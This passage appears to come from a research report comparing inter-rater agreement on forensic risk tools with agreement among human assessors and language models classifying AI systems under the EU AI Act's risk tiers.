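| PCL-R | Florida, civil commitment | 313 | 0.60 |
| PCL-R | Canada, court cases, mostly "dangerous offender" hearings | 102 | 0.59 |
| PCL-R | Belgium, offenders not held criminally responsible | 74 | 0.42 |
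| PCL-R | Texas, civil commitment, experts for opposing sides | 44 | 0.33 |
| Static-99 | New Jersey, routine prison assessments | 135 | 0.88 |
| Static-99 | Texas, routine prison assessments | 600 | 0.79 |

All the American PCL-R studies were of civil commitment cases, in which someone is confined after their prison sentence has ended because a court expects another sexual offence. This may explain part of the gap between countries, because an ICC depends on how varied the people are as well as on how careful the assessors are. If assessors reach an ICC of 0.90 in a mixed prison population, then make errors of the same size in a group whose true scores are half as spread out, the ICC falls to 0.69. People whom officials have already selected as dangerous are likely to have less varied scores. *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised* (Ismail and Looman, 2016),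 the source of the Canadian figure of 0.90, reports an ICC of 0.63 among the 96 men who had first scored 25 or more.

Evaluators also agree less on Static-99 scores when more is at stake. Olver and colleagues cite two studies of civil commitment that found ICCs of 0.61 and 0.62, well below those in the table for routine assessments. Small disagreements are common even in routine assessments, where ICCs are higher. In both New Jersey and Texas, the two evaluators gave different total scores to about 45% of the men.

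The best direct comparison of the tools is Miller, Otto and colleagues' *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings*, which studied both in the same Florida programme. The ICC was 0.78 for the Static-99 and 0.60 for the PCL-R. The evaluators worked for a state agency independent of the courts, so loyalty to a prosecutor or defendant is unlikely to explain the low PCL-R figure.

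### Records and judgment

Assessors agree more on items they can look up than on items that require an opinion. In Ismail and Looman's sample, the ICC was 0.90 for criminal versatility, which depends on how many kinds of offence a person has committed, and 0.86 for juvenile delinquency. It was 0.62 for callousness and 0.59 for pathological lying. The PCL-R manual shows the same pattern with lower ICCs, 0.82 for criminal versatility and 0.41 for failure to accept responsibility.

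An assessor scores versatility mostly by counting entries in a criminal record, so a colleague can check the score by repeating the count. To score lying, the assessor must decide how much lying is pathological and how far to believe what the person says in the interview. One evaluator in Ismail and Looman's study gave a man the top score for pathological lying because he had lied about his offences to avoid being caught. When someone challenged the score, she replied that the profile in the manual was "just an example". Another man got the top score for callousness because of the nature of his offences and his having cheated on his wife.

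*Taking "the boss" into the real world* (De Beuf, de Ruiter and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier research that found moderate to large correlations between how subjective a risk factor seemed and how much assessors disagreed about it. The paper also lists reasons why practitioners agree with each other less than researchers do. Practitioners differ more in training and experience, and supervisors check their work less often. They collect their own information, so two assessors may work from different facts. Their employers may want a particular result, for instance because a transfer depends on it.

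Differences in the facts assessors had can't fully explain their disagreement. Palo Alto University's *PCL-R Demonstrates Inadequate Field Reliability and Validity* reports that in the Belgian study, pairs of assessors in the same setting agreed less about antisocial conduct and lifestyle (an ICC of 0.28) than pairs split between a prison and a hospital (0.57).

De Beuf and colleagues also ran a field study at a secure youth care facility in the Netherlands. They compared 100 routine assessments by 12 clinicians with independent ratings by graduate-level researchers. With the tool, the START:AV, assessors rate 24 items and then judge the risk of each of eight outcomes, such as violence and self-injury, as low, moderate or high. Agreement on items and total scores was lower than in two earlier research studies, but agreement on the final judgements was moderate to good for most outcomes. The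 earlier studies set a modest standard for those judgements, with ICCs of only 0.51 and 0.60 for violence to others.

AI rules contain both factual items and items that require judgment. Assessors can mostly rely on records to determine whether a product rates the creditworthiness of private individuals, but deciding whether it poses a "significant risk" under Article 6(3) requires a judgment closer to scoring a person's callousness.

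### The allegiance experiment

In American civil commitment cases, experts hired by opposing sides tend to give different scores, each favouring the side that hired them. Prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores averaging about 24, while defence experts gave the same people about 18, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. Olver and colleagues put the gap in one such sample at 0.78 standard deviations on the PCL-R and 0.34 on the Static-99.

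These gaps don't prove that being hired changes an expert's judgement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out that lawyers look for experts they have reason to believe will support their side. Assessors differ enough to give lawyers plenty of choice. In a study of 321 Texas offenders that Ismail and Looman describe, at least 30% of the variation in PCL-R scores came from differences between assessors, some of whom consistently scored high or low.

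*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, describes an experiment in which lawyers could not choose the experts. The researchers recruited 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists from several American states by offering two days of free training. Of these, 108 returned to score case files for $100 each, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of them that they were working for the prosecution and told the rest that they were working for the defence.

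Each expert then met for 15 minutes with someone posing as a lawyer for that side. The supposed prosecutors said the offenders they brought to trial were a select group, more likely than other sex offenders to reoffend. The supposed defence lawyers stressed that not every sex offender poses a high risk. Both hinted at future work. All the experts then scored the same four files on the PCL-R and the Static-99R. The researchers dropped the data from four experts who guessed the deception, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a post on an advocacy group's blog.

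Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time with a gap that size, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was stronger on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R, where RSOL Wisconsin reports that the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four files. The researchers later sent the participants their scores to compare with the others', but Pacific Standard found that this did not persuade them that they were biased.

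Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, the supposed hiring must have caused the gap. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money, the briefing and the prospect of more work, since both groups had all three. It also had no neutral group, so the gap could come from prosecution experts scoring too high, defence experts scoring too low, or both. The effect may well be larger in real cases, where experts spend far more than 15 minutes with the lawyers who hire them.

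Experts can also agree on a score but disagree about what it means. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey in which the side an evaluator worked for explained much of the variation in how evaluators reported and interpreted Static-99R results. Evaluators can choose, for example, which comparison group to use to estimate an offender's rate of reoffending.

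These results suggest that AI rules risk biased ratings when they let providers classify their own products. A provider, or a consultant it pays, has a larger stake in the result than an expert earning $100 a file. There is also usually no opposing expert whose different rating would reveal the bias. Appointing assessors independently may help. Olver and colleagues mention a study of 36 Canadian dangerous-offender cases that found no allegiance effect and an ICC of 0.82, perhaps because courts had appointed many of the experts. But the Florida evaluators were also independent of both sides and still disagreed a good deal on the PCL-R.

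### What scoring errors do to prediction

In one review, fewer than 4% of the studies evaluating risk tools had examined agreement between assessors. Duwe and Rocque (2017), in *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment on Reliability*, knew of no study that had focused on how this agreement relates to prediction. They studied this using the MnSTARR, a tool that caseworkers in Minnesota prisons scored by hand. For people released in 2014, they compared the caseworkers' scores with automated scores on the same tool and checked which predicted reoffending better.

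The ICCs between caseworkers' scores and automated scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent. The automated scores still ranked people's risk more accurately, produced fewer wrong classifications and gave probabilities closer to the observed rates of reoffending. If the computer made no mistakes, two caseworkers would have agreed with each other somewhat less than with the computer, with ICCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

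Duwe explains how large the loss is in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*. He and Rocque divided the men into five groups to see whether greater disagreement reduced predictive accuracy more. Where the ICC was between 0.60 and 0.74, which researchers usually call good, the AUC was 0.05 lower for hand scoring than for automated scoring. Minnesota releases about 8,000 prisoners a year, and they estimated that hand scoring at this level of agreement would misclassify over 1,000 more of them. The state would lose about as much accuracy by replacing the best machine-learning method with the crudest way of adding up risk factors.

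The result is credible because a loss of this size is close to what the attenuation formula predicts. If the automated scores had an AUC of 0.75, random scoring errors that lowered the ICC between person and computer to about 0.67 would reduce the AUC by 0.06 or 0.07. De Beuf and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which studies with lower agreement found weaker prediction of reoffending. The figure of 1,000 errors is less credible because it depends on a cut-off, usually a predicted probability of 50%, and counts a false alarm and a missed offender as equally bad. Duwe also worked for the department that developed the tool, and the authors call the findings somewhat preliminary.

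Duwe and Rocque propose stricter labels for ICCs that would count anything below 0.75 as poor, including the average field result for the PCL-R. They also recommend that assessors record facts instead of opinions, such as whether a prisoner has had any visits instead of whether he is a "social isolate". Minnesota fully automated its risk tool in November 2016, and Duwe and Rocque expected each dollar spent on automation to save almost $22 within five years, mostly in staff time.

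Automation guarantees consistency, but it also repeats any errors in the data, such as missing convictions. Human judgement can improve predictions in ways that agreement statistics don't measure. In one study described in Palo Alto University's overview of PCL-R training, experienced clinicians' scores varied more than those of trained graduate students but predicted future violence better. The clinicians may have done better because they had interviewed the offenders, while the students had only read the files.

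### One point at a cut-off

A disagreement that hardly affects an ICC can still change a person's risk level. On the Static-99R, totals of 4 and 5 are "above average risk" and totals of 6 or more are "well above average risk", according to *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*.

Two assessors use a ten-item tool to score a hypothetical man who is 30 when he leaves prison. They agree on nine items, which give him 5 points: one each for his age, an earlier sex offence, an earlier conviction for non-sexual violence, four or more previous sentencing dates, and a victim outside his family. They disagree on whether the victim was a stranger, because the police report says that the victim had "seen him around". One assessor decides that the victim knew him and leaves the total at 5. The other treats the victim as a stranger and adds a point, which puts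 the man in the highest risk level.

*California Sexually Violent Predator (SVP) Evaluations in the Field*, a study of 395 people, found that evaluators' Static-99R scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. This would count as a success in many reliability studies. One point makes no difference to the risk level of a man with a score of 2, but it can change the level of a man with a score of 5. Assessors also agree least on high scores. *Does field reliability for Static-99 scores decrease as scores increase?* (Rice, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and most recent scores of 21,983 sex offenders. Only about 40% of those who first scored 6 had the same score later. Some of these changes may be real, since a man can grow older or acquire new convictions between assessments.

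The risk of a split decision depends heavily on how close a person's true score is to the cut-off. Olver and colleagues give the PCL-R a standard error of about 3 points. If errors follow a bell curve and two assessors work independently, they will land on opposite sides of the 30-point cut-off about 43% of the time for someone whose true score is 28, and about 1% of the time for someone whose true score is 22. An average over all cases is therefore a poor guide to reliability near the cut-off.

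Two tools can use the same names for levels and still disagree. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* compared the Static-99R with the VRS-SO, which includes factors that can change during treatment. Both tools sort people into the same five levels, but they put only 35% of 1,404 men in the same one. Of the 362 men whom the Static-99R put in the top level, 126 were at least two levels lower on the VRS-SO. Some disagreement is legitimate because the tools measure different things, but a court that sees only one of the labels can't know whether the other tool disagrees.

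### Training, consultation and second scores

Training appears to improve agreement between evaluators. Among 14 evaluators who scored 558 Texas offenders on the PCL-R, differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variation in total scores. Olver and colleagues report that this fell to 20% among those with formal training. Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* describes the evidence as indirect, which is fair because only three of the 14 evaluators lacked the training. It was also not randomly assigned, so those three may have differed in other ways.

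The strongest field result comes from Ismail and Looman's study of two Canadian institutions, where assessors were all trained, consulted the manual while scoring, and typically discussed each case with another clinician who knew the offender. The ICC was 0.90, slightly higher than the manual's own figure, even though half the pairs of assessments were more than two years apart. About 78% of the paired scores were within three points of each other. The study probably overstates agreement somewhat, because the second assessors could have seen the first scores. It also can't show which of these practices mattered most.

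*An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy* (2018) also found adequate to strong agreement among trained raters using the LS/CMI, a general tool for assessing offenders' risks and needs. It tested how well trained people could score, which is easier than scoring as well under a normal workload. The New Jersey Static-99 result is better evidence because it came from routine practice.

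Averaging two independent scores is a more predictable remedy. If a single score has a reliability of r, the average of two scores has a reliability of 2r / (1 + r). The Florida PCL-R figure of 0.60 therefore rises to 0.75, which is what Miller and colleagues found, according to Ismail and Looman. A third assessor would raise it to about 0.82. The gain comes from errors that cancel out, so averaging does not remove a bias that the assessors share. For example, two consultants working for the same provider could both lean towards the lower tier.

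Double scoring also helps only with the part of the decision that the score covers. The California study included 100 cases in which the first two evaluators disagreed about whether the person met the legal criteria for commitment. Agreement on Static-99R scores in these cases was still good to excellent. The disagreement must have been mostly about something else, such as a diagnosis or how to apply the legal test, so a more reliable Static-99R score would have done little to resolve it.

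## Experiments in which several assessors classify the same AI systems

Only one published experiment appears to have measured how much people agree when they sort the same AI systems into the EU AI Act's risk tiers. In *Tough Decisions?*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023) gave 16 people one-sentence descriptions of AI systems and asked them to classify each as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk under a draft of the Act. Seven participants had a legal background and nine had a technical one. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 on four easy cases and 0.23 on four hard ones.

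### A decision tree for the Act

Hanif and colleagues ran the experiment to test a decision tree they had made from the draft Act. Its 20 questions cover the values the Act protects and a system's objective, domain and technology. Each participant classified four systems using only the Act, then the other four with the tree. The researchers rotated the systems so that each received eight classifications without the tree and eight with it.

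The draft dealt directly with the easy cases: a spam filter, emotion recognition for patients, remote biometric identification of political protesters, and a chatbot that people might mistake for a human. The hard cases, which other authors had already described as difficult, were a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep him driving, social robots for children with autism, automatic speech transcription, and software that assesses the risk of reoffending.

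The researchers measured accuracy only on the easy cases, because the hard ones had no settled answers.

| | Lawyers | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on easy cases, without the tree | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 61.1% (11 of 18) | 65.6% (21 of 32) |
| Correct on easy cases, with the tree | 78.6% (11 of 14) | 66.7% (12 of 18) | 71.9% (23 of 32) |
| Alpha on easy cases, without the tree | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
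| Alpha on easy cases, with the tree | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Alpha on hard cases, without the tree | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Alpha on hard cases, with the tree | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

With the tree, participants as a whole were more accurate on the easy cases and agreed on them more. On the hard cases, their agreement fell almost to chance. These cases had no reference answers, so it is unknown whether accuracy on them also fell.

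Among the lawyers, accuracy rose and agreement fell on the same cases. This is possible because people can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose five of ten assessors choose the right tier for a system and the other five all choose the same wrong one. Then 20 of the 45 pairs of assessors agree (44%). With a tool, six choose the right tier and the other four spread over all three wrong tiers, so accuracy rises from 50% to 60% but only 16 pairs agree (36%). A tool can have this effect if it corrects a common misreading but also gives people new ways to make mistakes.

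Hanif and colleagues suspect that the lawyers had an intuitive sense of the right tier and that using the tree led them away from it. A longer list of questions creates more chances to disagree. If two lawyers have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of five questions, they will agree on all five only 77% of the time. Only some of these disagreements will change the tier.

These explanations may be unnecessary, because the changes are tiny. The rise in accuracy from 65.6% to 71.9% comes from two more correct answers, one from a lawyer and one from someone else. If the answers were independent, the tree's true effect could be anything from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 29. The lawyers' alphas are even less reliable. Only two lawyers classified the spam filter with the tree, so their agreement on that case depends on a single pair of answers. The people who classified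 a system with the tree were also different from those who classified it without, and everyone used the tree second, after some practice.

The experiment is stronger evidence that agreement among untrained assessors is low than that the tree helps or hurts. Without the tree, participants misclassified 11 of the 32 easy cases. Even allowing for the small sample, similar people would probably get nearly one in five such cases wrong, or more.

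Some features of the experiment may have made agreement look lower than it would be in practice. Participants spent about 95 seconds on each case without the tree, and one lawyer finished all four in 57 seconds. A company deciding whether to spend hundreds of thousands of euros on compliance would take longer. Participants also had to choose a single tier, although the researchers thought the robots for autistic children could be either high or limited risk. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been only about labels.

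The answer key is debatable too. It places emotion recognition for patients in the high tier, but the 2021 draft also imposed transparency duties on emotion recognition, so participants had some reason to answer "limited". *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif, 2023), the thesis that reports the experiment, attributes much of the difficulty of the hard cases to unclear terms and a lack of context.

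A more precise study would need about 250 systems to estimate agreement to within 5 percentage points, assuming two assessors agreed on about 80% of cases. No such study seems to exist. The nearest recent work is *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), in which four people independently sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories. Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters agreed most on which requirements concern documentation and least on which ones point to risks specific to AI, which takes more expert judgement to decide. Assessors using forensic tools show the same pattern. However, sorting the requirements for high-risk systems is a different task from deciding which systems are high-risk.

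### Unclear cases under the drafts

Before the Act became law, two German groups classified larger collections of systems. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Initiative examined 106 systems that companies use in areas such as marketing, production and human resources. It classified 19 as high-risk and 44 as low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

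One unclear case was a system that uses trackside cameras and software to spot damaged parts on passing freight trains. The software is not part of the train or the track, but a crack it misses could cause an accident. Another was the AI software that General Motors used to design a lighter seat bracket. The bracket matters for safety because seat belts attach to it, but the software is never installed in the car.

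The appliedAI Initiative did not compare assessors, but its figures allow a rough guess at how much they might disagree. If two assessors agreed on every clear case and each tossed a coin for every unclear one, they would agree on about 80% of the systems, excluding the possibly prohibited one, and kappa would be 0.58. Agreement would be lower if they consistently resolved their doubts in opposite directions. The appliedAI Initiative expected companies in doubt to choose the high tier, while its discussions with European institutions suggested that most unclear cases could fall into the lower one. If one assessor put all 42 unclear cases in the high tier and the other put them all in the low tier, they would agree on 60% of the systems and kappa would be 0.27.

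Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, came closer to testing agreement. They took descriptions of German AI projects from a public database and had two computer scientists and one legal scholar independently classify each project under the Act's 2021 draft. The three then compared their answers and resolved the differences they could. About 30% of the systems fell into at least one of the draft's regulated tiers.

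That share describes the result after discussion, so it doesn't measure how often the three agreed at first. Hauer and colleagues report that only the computer scientists recognised some systems as high-risk, and only the legal scholar recognised others. They conclude that classification needs both kinds of expert. A company that leaves classification to its legal department or its engineers alone could therefore miss high-risk systems, even if those assessors all agree.

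The share of unclear cases depends heavily on how researchers work. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combines the 106 company systems with 535 from Hauer and colleagues, and marks about one in ten of the total as unclear. If the 42 company systems first marked unclear are still marked that way, only about 4% of the systems from Hauer and colleagues can be unclear, compared with 40% of the company systems. The law was much the same, but Hauer and colleagues had first removed projects with vague descriptions, several applications or no identifiable AI component. They also discussed the doubtful cases until they had settled most of them. Regulators can't remove a product from the market because its description is confusing, so they would probably face a higher share of unclear cases than 4%.

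### Practitioners with their own systems

The people who build or manage products will classify most of them. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 such practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees, using the final text of the Act. The researchers built a web tool that asks a series of questions and reports the tier. The tool can classify a system as both high-risk and subject to transparency duties, which removes one source of false disagreement in the earlier experiment.

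The researchers first watched 11 practitioners use the tool on real projects, such as software that looks for fights in live video from trains. Many struggled to decide whether their product was an "AI system". The term "safety component" also caused difficulty, partly because the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define it differently. Someone who knew the machinery definition could apply it to the AI Act and get the wrong tier without noticing. Five of the ten who answered a later questionnaire felt confident using the tool on their own.

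The other 67 practitioners used an improved version without an observer. Afterwards, 21 of them (31%) said they had found particular questions difficult. Nine named the question about Annex I, which asks whether one of 20 EU product laws covers the system and requires an outside body to check it. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of laws on subjects as different as lifts and medical devices, and an engineer who specialises in one kind of product may know only one of these laws well.

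These figures measure perceived difficulty. Schnitzer and colleagues could not measure agreement because each practitioner classified a different system. The 31% could also be a poor guide to the number of mistakes, because practitioners who confidently misread a definition would have reported no difficulty, and some who struggled may have reached the right tier.

The practitioners opened the tool's definitions and examples most often, and links to the text of the Act helped them least. Only 9% clicked to get an expert's contact details, but the group rated access to an expert as the most helpful support. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that people value an expert highly when they need one and hardly at all otherwise. They recommend an official catalogue of classified examples that explains the reasoning for each step.

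### Language models as assessors

Language models can classify hundreds of systems quickly, and researchers can give every model the same facts. In its 2026 study of German startups, the appliedAI Institute for Europe had five models from different developers classify every use that it found on the startups' websites. The tier with the most votes became the provisional label, and ties went to the lower tier. Two people then independently reviewed each label. If both accepted it, it became final. Otherwise, they discussed the case and chose the most reasonable tier.

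The institute published a table that compares the models' labels with the final labels. The table leaves out the 69 startups that the institute could not classify.

| Final label | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency | Models: low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| Total | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

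The models' label matched the final one for 501 of the 559 startups (89.6%). The totals imply chance agreement of 34.6%, so kappa is

(0.896 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346) = 0.84

The reviewers were not independent of the models. If they had been, this result would be excellent. They saw each label and the models' reasons before giving their own opinion, and a reviewer who reads a confident explanation of why a product is low-risk will tend to accept it, especially after several hundred similar ones. The institute's experts had also revised the models' instructions when the models repeatedly got certain kinds of use wrong, so the labels already reflected some of the reviewers' views.

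The pattern of corrections also suggests that the reviewers didn't classify the startups independently of the models' labels. They changed 58 labels, 57 of them downward, and moved 55 startups out of the high tier but none into it. The models had put 362 startups in the two lower tiers. If the reviewers' checks had been fully independent, the models' rate of missed high-risk startups would be below about 0.8% by the 3/n rule, which is hard to believe for a task on which lawyers disagree. The reviewers probably examined high-tier labels more closely than lower-tier ones.

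Dropping the 69 startups raises the figure further, because assessors would be most likely to disagree on them. If the models and an independent reviewer had disagreed on all 69, raw agreement would fall to about 80% and kappa to about 0.69. That assumption is pessimistic, but leaving the startups out amounts to assuming they would have been no harder to classify than the rest.

The models' main error was to put 49 of the 270 low-risk startups (18%) in the high tier. Their error rate on individual uses may have been much lower, because each startup took the tier of its riskiest use. If the models had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each use, they would put about 18.5% of startups with four low-risk uses in the high tier. An assessor who labels whole companies will therefore look less reliable than one who labels single products, even if both misjudge individual uses at the same rate.

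The institute could learn more from the data it already has. The two reviewers' opinions before discussion would measure human agreement, although the models' labels influenced those opinions. The five models' individual votes would show how consistently different models apply the same instructions. Even complete agreement between the models would not prove that their labels were correct, since they all used the same description and the same reading of the law.

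In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested classification on invented systems. They used a language model to write 339 scenarios across the tiers. A small model from the French developer Mistral, with access to the Act's articles, then classified each scenario by tier. The results below include the F1 score, which combines the share of a tier's scenarios that the model identified with the share of its assignments to that tier that were correct.

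| Intended tier | Scenarios | Share found | Share of picks correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

The model did well on the two highest tiers and badly on the lowest. It correctly classified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios and put most of the rest in the limited tier. Its accuracy across all four tiers was 71%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

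The correct answer in this benchmark is the tier for which the researchers asked the first model to write a scenario. No panel of assessors confirmed these answers, and Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the data. The score therefore measures how well one model can identify the tier given to another. This is easier than classifying a real product, because the scenarios often repeat the language of the law. One describes a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers to buy things "without their conscious awareness", and a company selling such a product would be unlikely to describe it that way on its website.

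The poor result on the lower tiers also stems from how Davvetas and colleagues define limited-risk systems, partly as ones that operate in or near critical domains without posing significant harm. The Act instead attaches transparency duties to specific features, such as talking to people or producing synthetic images. A model that followed the Act closely could therefore be marked wrong. The correct tier is also unclear for some scenarios at the top of the scale. The researchers mention a system that manipulates social media posts to influence voters, which could be either high-risk or prohibited.

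Newer and larger models would probably do better, but a specialised product is not always an improvement. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the Act to five assistants built for this kind of work. Only two consistently beat ordinary models with web search or document retrieval. In the harder version of the test, a simulated user challenged each answer as a possible hallucination, and the researchers scored the reply. This matters for classification because a provider who dislikes a high-risk result can keep objecting until the assistant gives a lower one. However, the study did not test whether different assistants put the same system in the same tier.

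### Agreement on compliance

Assessors who agree on a system's tier must still decide whether it meets the tier's requirements. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *AIReg-Bench*. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts from the technical documents of fictional AI systems, all designed to be high-risk. Each excerpt went to three of six people with legal training, who scored how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

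Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions. It is about twice the figure for easy cases in the experiment by Hanif and colleagues. The two can't be compared directly because Marino's assessors scored detailed documents on a five-point scale after a training session, while Hanif's chose tiers from single sentences. The higher alpha therefore doesn't show that compliance is easier to judge than risk.

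Much of the disagreement came from two assessors. One scored systems 0.92 points too low on average and the other 0.60 points too high, and excluding them raises alpha to 0.786. Forensic evaluators show similar individual differences in strictness. The most extreme disagreement was over a document about risk management for a credit-scoring system, which three assessors scored 1, 5 and 5. If a regulator had used only one of them, the provider's result would have depended on which one.

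Marino and colleagues then compared ten language models with the median of the three human scores. The weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These values cannot be compared directly with the agreement between individual lawyers, because the median cancels out much of each person's strictness or leniency and is therefore easier to match than a single colleague's score. A fair comparison would test each lawyer against the median of other lawyers.

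The models were also biased. o3 mini gave a higher compliance score than the human median for 54% of the excerpts and a lower one for about 2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but it matched the humans less well on every other measure. A provider that used a lenient model to check its own documents would be falsely reassured every time it ran the check.

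### Why assessors disagree

Assessors may disagree because they lack facts about the system, because the law is vague, or because one of them has made a mistake. Official guidance can help most when the law is vague. It can also reduce some mistakes, but it can't supply missing facts about the system.

Missing facts account for many of the cases that the appliedAI Institute for Europe could not classify. One startup sells software that predicts faults in lithium-ion batteries. The software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a power grid or a regulated product, which is unclear from the startup's website. Another startup offers an agent that scans the news. Transparency duties would apply if the agent writes its own summaries, but it may only select articles. Two lawyers who agreed completely about the law would still reach different tiers if they guessed differently about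 these facts.

Guidance can at least specify which facts an assessor must collect. Schnitzer and colleagues redesigned their tool to ask about a system's inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight before the legal questions, because practitioners answered more confidently once they had described the system clearly. This doesn't help when the facts don't exist yet. Practitioners whose products were still in development, or had many functions, often couldn't state their purpose. The only remedy is to classify the system again once they have decided on a purpose.

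Vague law causes assessors to disagree even when they all have the facts. The draft treated the allocation of tasks to workers as a high-risk use but did not define "task". A truck driver may receive a route from an AI system as a suggestion or as an order. The appliedAI Initiative suggested in 2023 that the route should count as a task only if the driver would face negative consequences for ignoring it. Someone else could reasonably count any instruction from an employer's software as a task. The Commission can settle this in guidance by choosing one reading and giving examples. For consistency, its choice of reading matters less than whether everyone uses the same one.

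The Commission's draft guidelines already address some questions on which assessors might disagree, such as whether having a human reviewer lowers a system's tier. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, the guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a factor in deciding whether a system is high-risk. Assessors who read the guidelines therefore have little room to disagree on this question.

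Other questions can only be settled by changing the law or by a court ruling. Germany's rules on critical infrastructure, for example, use thresholds such as 500,000 users for an intelligent transport system. If each country applied its own threshold, the same traffic software could be high-risk in one country and not in another, however carefully assessors worked. The Council of the EU therefore proposed a shared European definition of critical infrastructure in late 2022.

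Guidance can also replace one vague term with another. The Commission's 2025 guidance on the definition of an AI system excludes some software because of its "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust its output. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the guidance doesn't specify how limited the capacity must be. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (*What are AI systems?*, 2026) argue that the main criterion, the ability to "infer how to generate outputs", is still ambiguous when applied to real examples. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether the Act covers a product before they consider its tier.

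Assessor error is different because one of the answers is wrong. Several practitioners in the company study considered possible misuse of their system when answering the questions about prohibited practices. The Act's tiers depend mainly on intended use, so these practitioners sometimes chose the wrong one. Clearer questions and worked examples can prevent this mistake if assessors read them. Guidance helps less when an assessor knows the rules but is consistently stricter or more lenient than colleagues. A second assessor, or regular practice on cases with known answers, is a better remedy for that. Guidance also won't remove a provider's incentive to choose a lower tier.

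No study has measured how much of the disagreement between assessors comes from missing information, vague law or assessors' mistakes. Researchers could find out by having several assessors independently classify the same systems from short product descriptions. The assessors would classify the systems again after receiving a full set of facts, and once more after receiving the official guidance. A control group that reclassified the systems without new information would show how much people change their minds anyway. Disagreements that disappeared with the extra facts would be due to missing information, and those that disappeared with the guidance would be due to vague law or to mistakes that the guidance corrected. An independent panel could then read the assessors' written reasons for the remaining disagreements and decide whether one of them had made a mistake or the law still supported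 both answers.

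## Records of tier assignment under rules already in force

Several governments already sort AI systems into tiers and publish some of the results. Unlike the experiments, these records cover systems in actual use, and officials who choose a high tier must then meet the extra duties it brings. But almost every entry comes from a single assessor, usually the organisation that uses the system, so it can't show which tier a second assessor would have chosen. Systems that nobody reported are missing from the records. The most informative cases are the few in which an auditor, or the same agency at a later date, re-examined the same systems.

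### Canada's scored questionnaire

A Canadian federal department that wants to automate an administrative decision must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official description as of 28 May 2026, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.

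| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The data questions can add slightly more points than the impact questions, which cover matters such as rights, health, economic interests and how easily a decision can be reversed.

The mitigation questions produce a separate score of up to 77 points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score if the mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, which in practice means 62 points, and deducts nothing if it falls short.

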